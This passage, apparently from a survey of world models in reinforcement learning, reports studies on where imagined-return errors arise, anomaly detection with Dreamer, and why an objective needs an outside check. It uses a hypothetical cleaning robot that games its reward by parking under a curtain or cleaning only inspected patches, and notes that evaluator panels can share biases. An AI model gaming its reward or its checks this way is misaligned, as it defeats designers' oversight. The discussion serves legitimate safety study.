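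In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, replacing the steps around events, an average of 2.8 of DIAMOND's 60 steps, removed 69% of the return error. Replacing random steps increased the error by 4%, and replacing every step removed 86%. Across 44 combinations of model and game that passed reliability checks, restoring events removed a median of 70% of the error. It beat the random control in 39 of the 44, with a median advantage of 44 percentage points.

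Liu and Tang then chose steps by how badly the model had drawn them, using three standard measures of image error.

| Steps replaced with real ones | Median share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Events | 70% |
| Random steps | 17% |
| Largest squared pixel error | 15% |
| Largest structural difference (SSIM) | 11% |
| Largest perceptual difference (LPIPS) | 15% |

Choosing the worst-looking frames was slightly less useful than choosing at random. The models rendered event frames about as well as other frames, with a median pixel-error ratio of 0.85. A missed reward may involve only a few pixels, such as a ball touching a paddle, so it hardly affects an observation loss.

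Although a return is a sum of rewards, errors in it need not occur at events, because a model can also generate rewards that never happened. Restoring the real events would not remove those errors, so the result means that the models mostly missed real rewards. To check this, Liu and Tang also replaced everything except the events. By their criterion, errors at events dominated in 33 of the 44 cases and errors elsewhere in five, while six cases were unclear.

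The clearest exception was DIAMOND on Boxing, where the imagined return was 6.67 and the real one was 2.31. Restoring events removed only 12% of the error, while restoring all other steps removed 72%. The detector registered points in DIAMOND's generated frames at moments when nobody scored. But when Liu and Tang used DIAMOND's own reward model instead of the detector, the error was mostly at events. The location of the error in this game therefore depends on which network assigns rewards to the generated frames.

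The overall result doesn't depend on the detector. Liu and Tang repeated the test with the models' own reward heads, using the 25 cases in which a head was reliable on real frames. Events had the advantage in all 25, by a median of 46 points. They also had the advantage in six further cases from games that the detector could not read reliably.

Most of the missed rewards were absent rather than late. On Freeway, a simple model that Liu and Tang trained themselves reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step and only 15% within eight steps of it. A diffusion model trained on the same data reproduced 94% at the right step and cut the return error by about three quarters. The improvement seems to come from the diffusion model's network, because the same network also did well when Liu and Tang trained it to make a single deterministic prediction.

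Restoring events also improved decisions. Liu and Tang ranked eight possible plans from each of 150 game states by imagined return. In all seven cases that passed their checks, restoring the events made the ranking more accurate, while restoring random steps made little difference. The test needs the real outcome, so it can help explain a bad plan only afterwards.

Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, look for the important steps without a list of events. They replace many combinations of steps with real transitions and calculate each step's average effect on the return, called its *Shapley value*. DIAMOND overestimated the return in Pong by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 after 2,000. In each of the 14 trajectories with a gap after 100 steps, a few real transitions were enough to correct the predicted outcome. Choosing them by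 Shapley value required an average of 2.7 transitions, compared with 6.0 when choosing by image error.

The harm can also appear long after its cause. In another test, the screen went black 15 times during a game of Pong. Only two of these blackouts made the agent lose points, and one of those losses came 64 steps after the blackout. The method swaps the next state and the reward together, so it identifies which step caused the loss but not the kind of error.

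### Comparing predictions with events during operation

Agents like Dreamer, which act without lookahead, usually have no further use for their world model once training ends. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept Dreamer 3's model running to detect anomalies. At every step, the model predicts the next 16 observations and rewards. Once those steps have passed, the system calculates the average absolute difference between predicted and actual values, separately for observations and rewards. A large error could trigger an emergency stop.

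Domberg and Schildbach trained agents normally and then changed the simulation without warning. When they increased gravity by half, a walking figure fell to its knees, and both the observation error and the reward error rose. When they tripled the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow to imitate a faulty motor, the observation error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, and the reward error also rose sharply. The elbow's rotation speed showed the largest discrepancy, which helps locate the fault.

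The method also works with images. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Domberg and Schildbach pushed the craft to one side, but the model predicted that it would keep descending. Subtracting the predicted image from the real one showed where in the image the unexpected event had happened. In another test, the observation error peaked when someone hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick.

When gravity changed in these tests, the reward for walking stayed the same. The figure fell, but the model predicted that it would keep walking and so predicted the reward for walking. A high reward error here therefore does not show that the reward head was wrong. To test the head itself, designers would have to run it on the figure's actual, fallen state.

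Setting a threshold for the alarm is also hard. The robot arm's observation error peaked at about 1.5 while it was picking up a ball normally, higher than after the fault. Some other changes had no clear effect on the average error, though they often showed in individual variables. Domberg and Schildbach caution that a prediction error reveals that a situation is abnormal, but not what it means or whether it is dangerous. Behaviour can also be harmful without being abnormal, as it is under the curtain.

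### Why the objective needs an outside check

Suppose a robot's observations, rewards and returns all match its predictions, the members of its ensemble agree, and its critic is accurate. These results show that the robot can predict the reward it was given and plan for it. They would be just as likely if that reward were wrong, because robots in two households with different wishes can have identical training histories.

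Outside evidence can come from people or from a *withheld success measure*, which designers never use in training. For the cleaning robot, someone could wipe a white cloth across ten random patches of floor every week. This test is cheap and gives consistent results, but it measures only dirt. A person may also notice that the robot has scratched the furniture, which nobody had thought to measure.

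Either check can reveal misspecification, provided it compares the robot's plan with an alternative. A dirty floor alone is not enough evidence, because there might have been no plan that could clean it. But if parking earns the highest possible reward and sweeping leaves the floor cleaner, the reward is misspecified, because the behaviour that maximises it is not the best one for the designers.

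Neither check can prove that the objective is right. If a reviewer inspects 100 randomly chosen days and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a robot with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 100 inspections. The 3% limit applies only to conditions like those on the inspected days, so it doesn't cover a robot that meets its first curtain when the household moves.

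The check also has to be independent of the fault. *Towards Safe World Models* makes this point about using world models to evaluate other agents. The evaluation is less useful if the world model shares data or components with the agent being tested. A success measure that uses the robot's own dust sensor would count parking under the curtain as a success, and so might a person watching a video in which the floor isn't visible.

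Adding judges helps only with mistakes they don't share, because averaging leaves a common bias in place. Agreement doesn't rule out such a bias. If three people watch the video and give parking 11, 12 and 13 points, their scores are close, but all far too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error without an external reference or further assumptions. Here, a fourth person who lifts the curtain could provide that reference.

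AI judges seem to share many of their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

People can also judge a plan before the agent carries it out, as in ReQueST. This can prevent harm, but the judgement is only as reliable as the model's prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan will leave the floor clean, even a careful reviewer will approve it.

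A success measure loses its value if designers train on it. If they trained the robot on the cloth test, the test would become part of the given reward, and if it always used the same ten patches, the robot could learn to clean only those. Choosing the best of many trained robots by the cloth test has a similar but weaker effect, since it favours robots that happen to do well on those patches. Designers can limit this by changing the patches and by keeping a separate inspection for the robot they choose.
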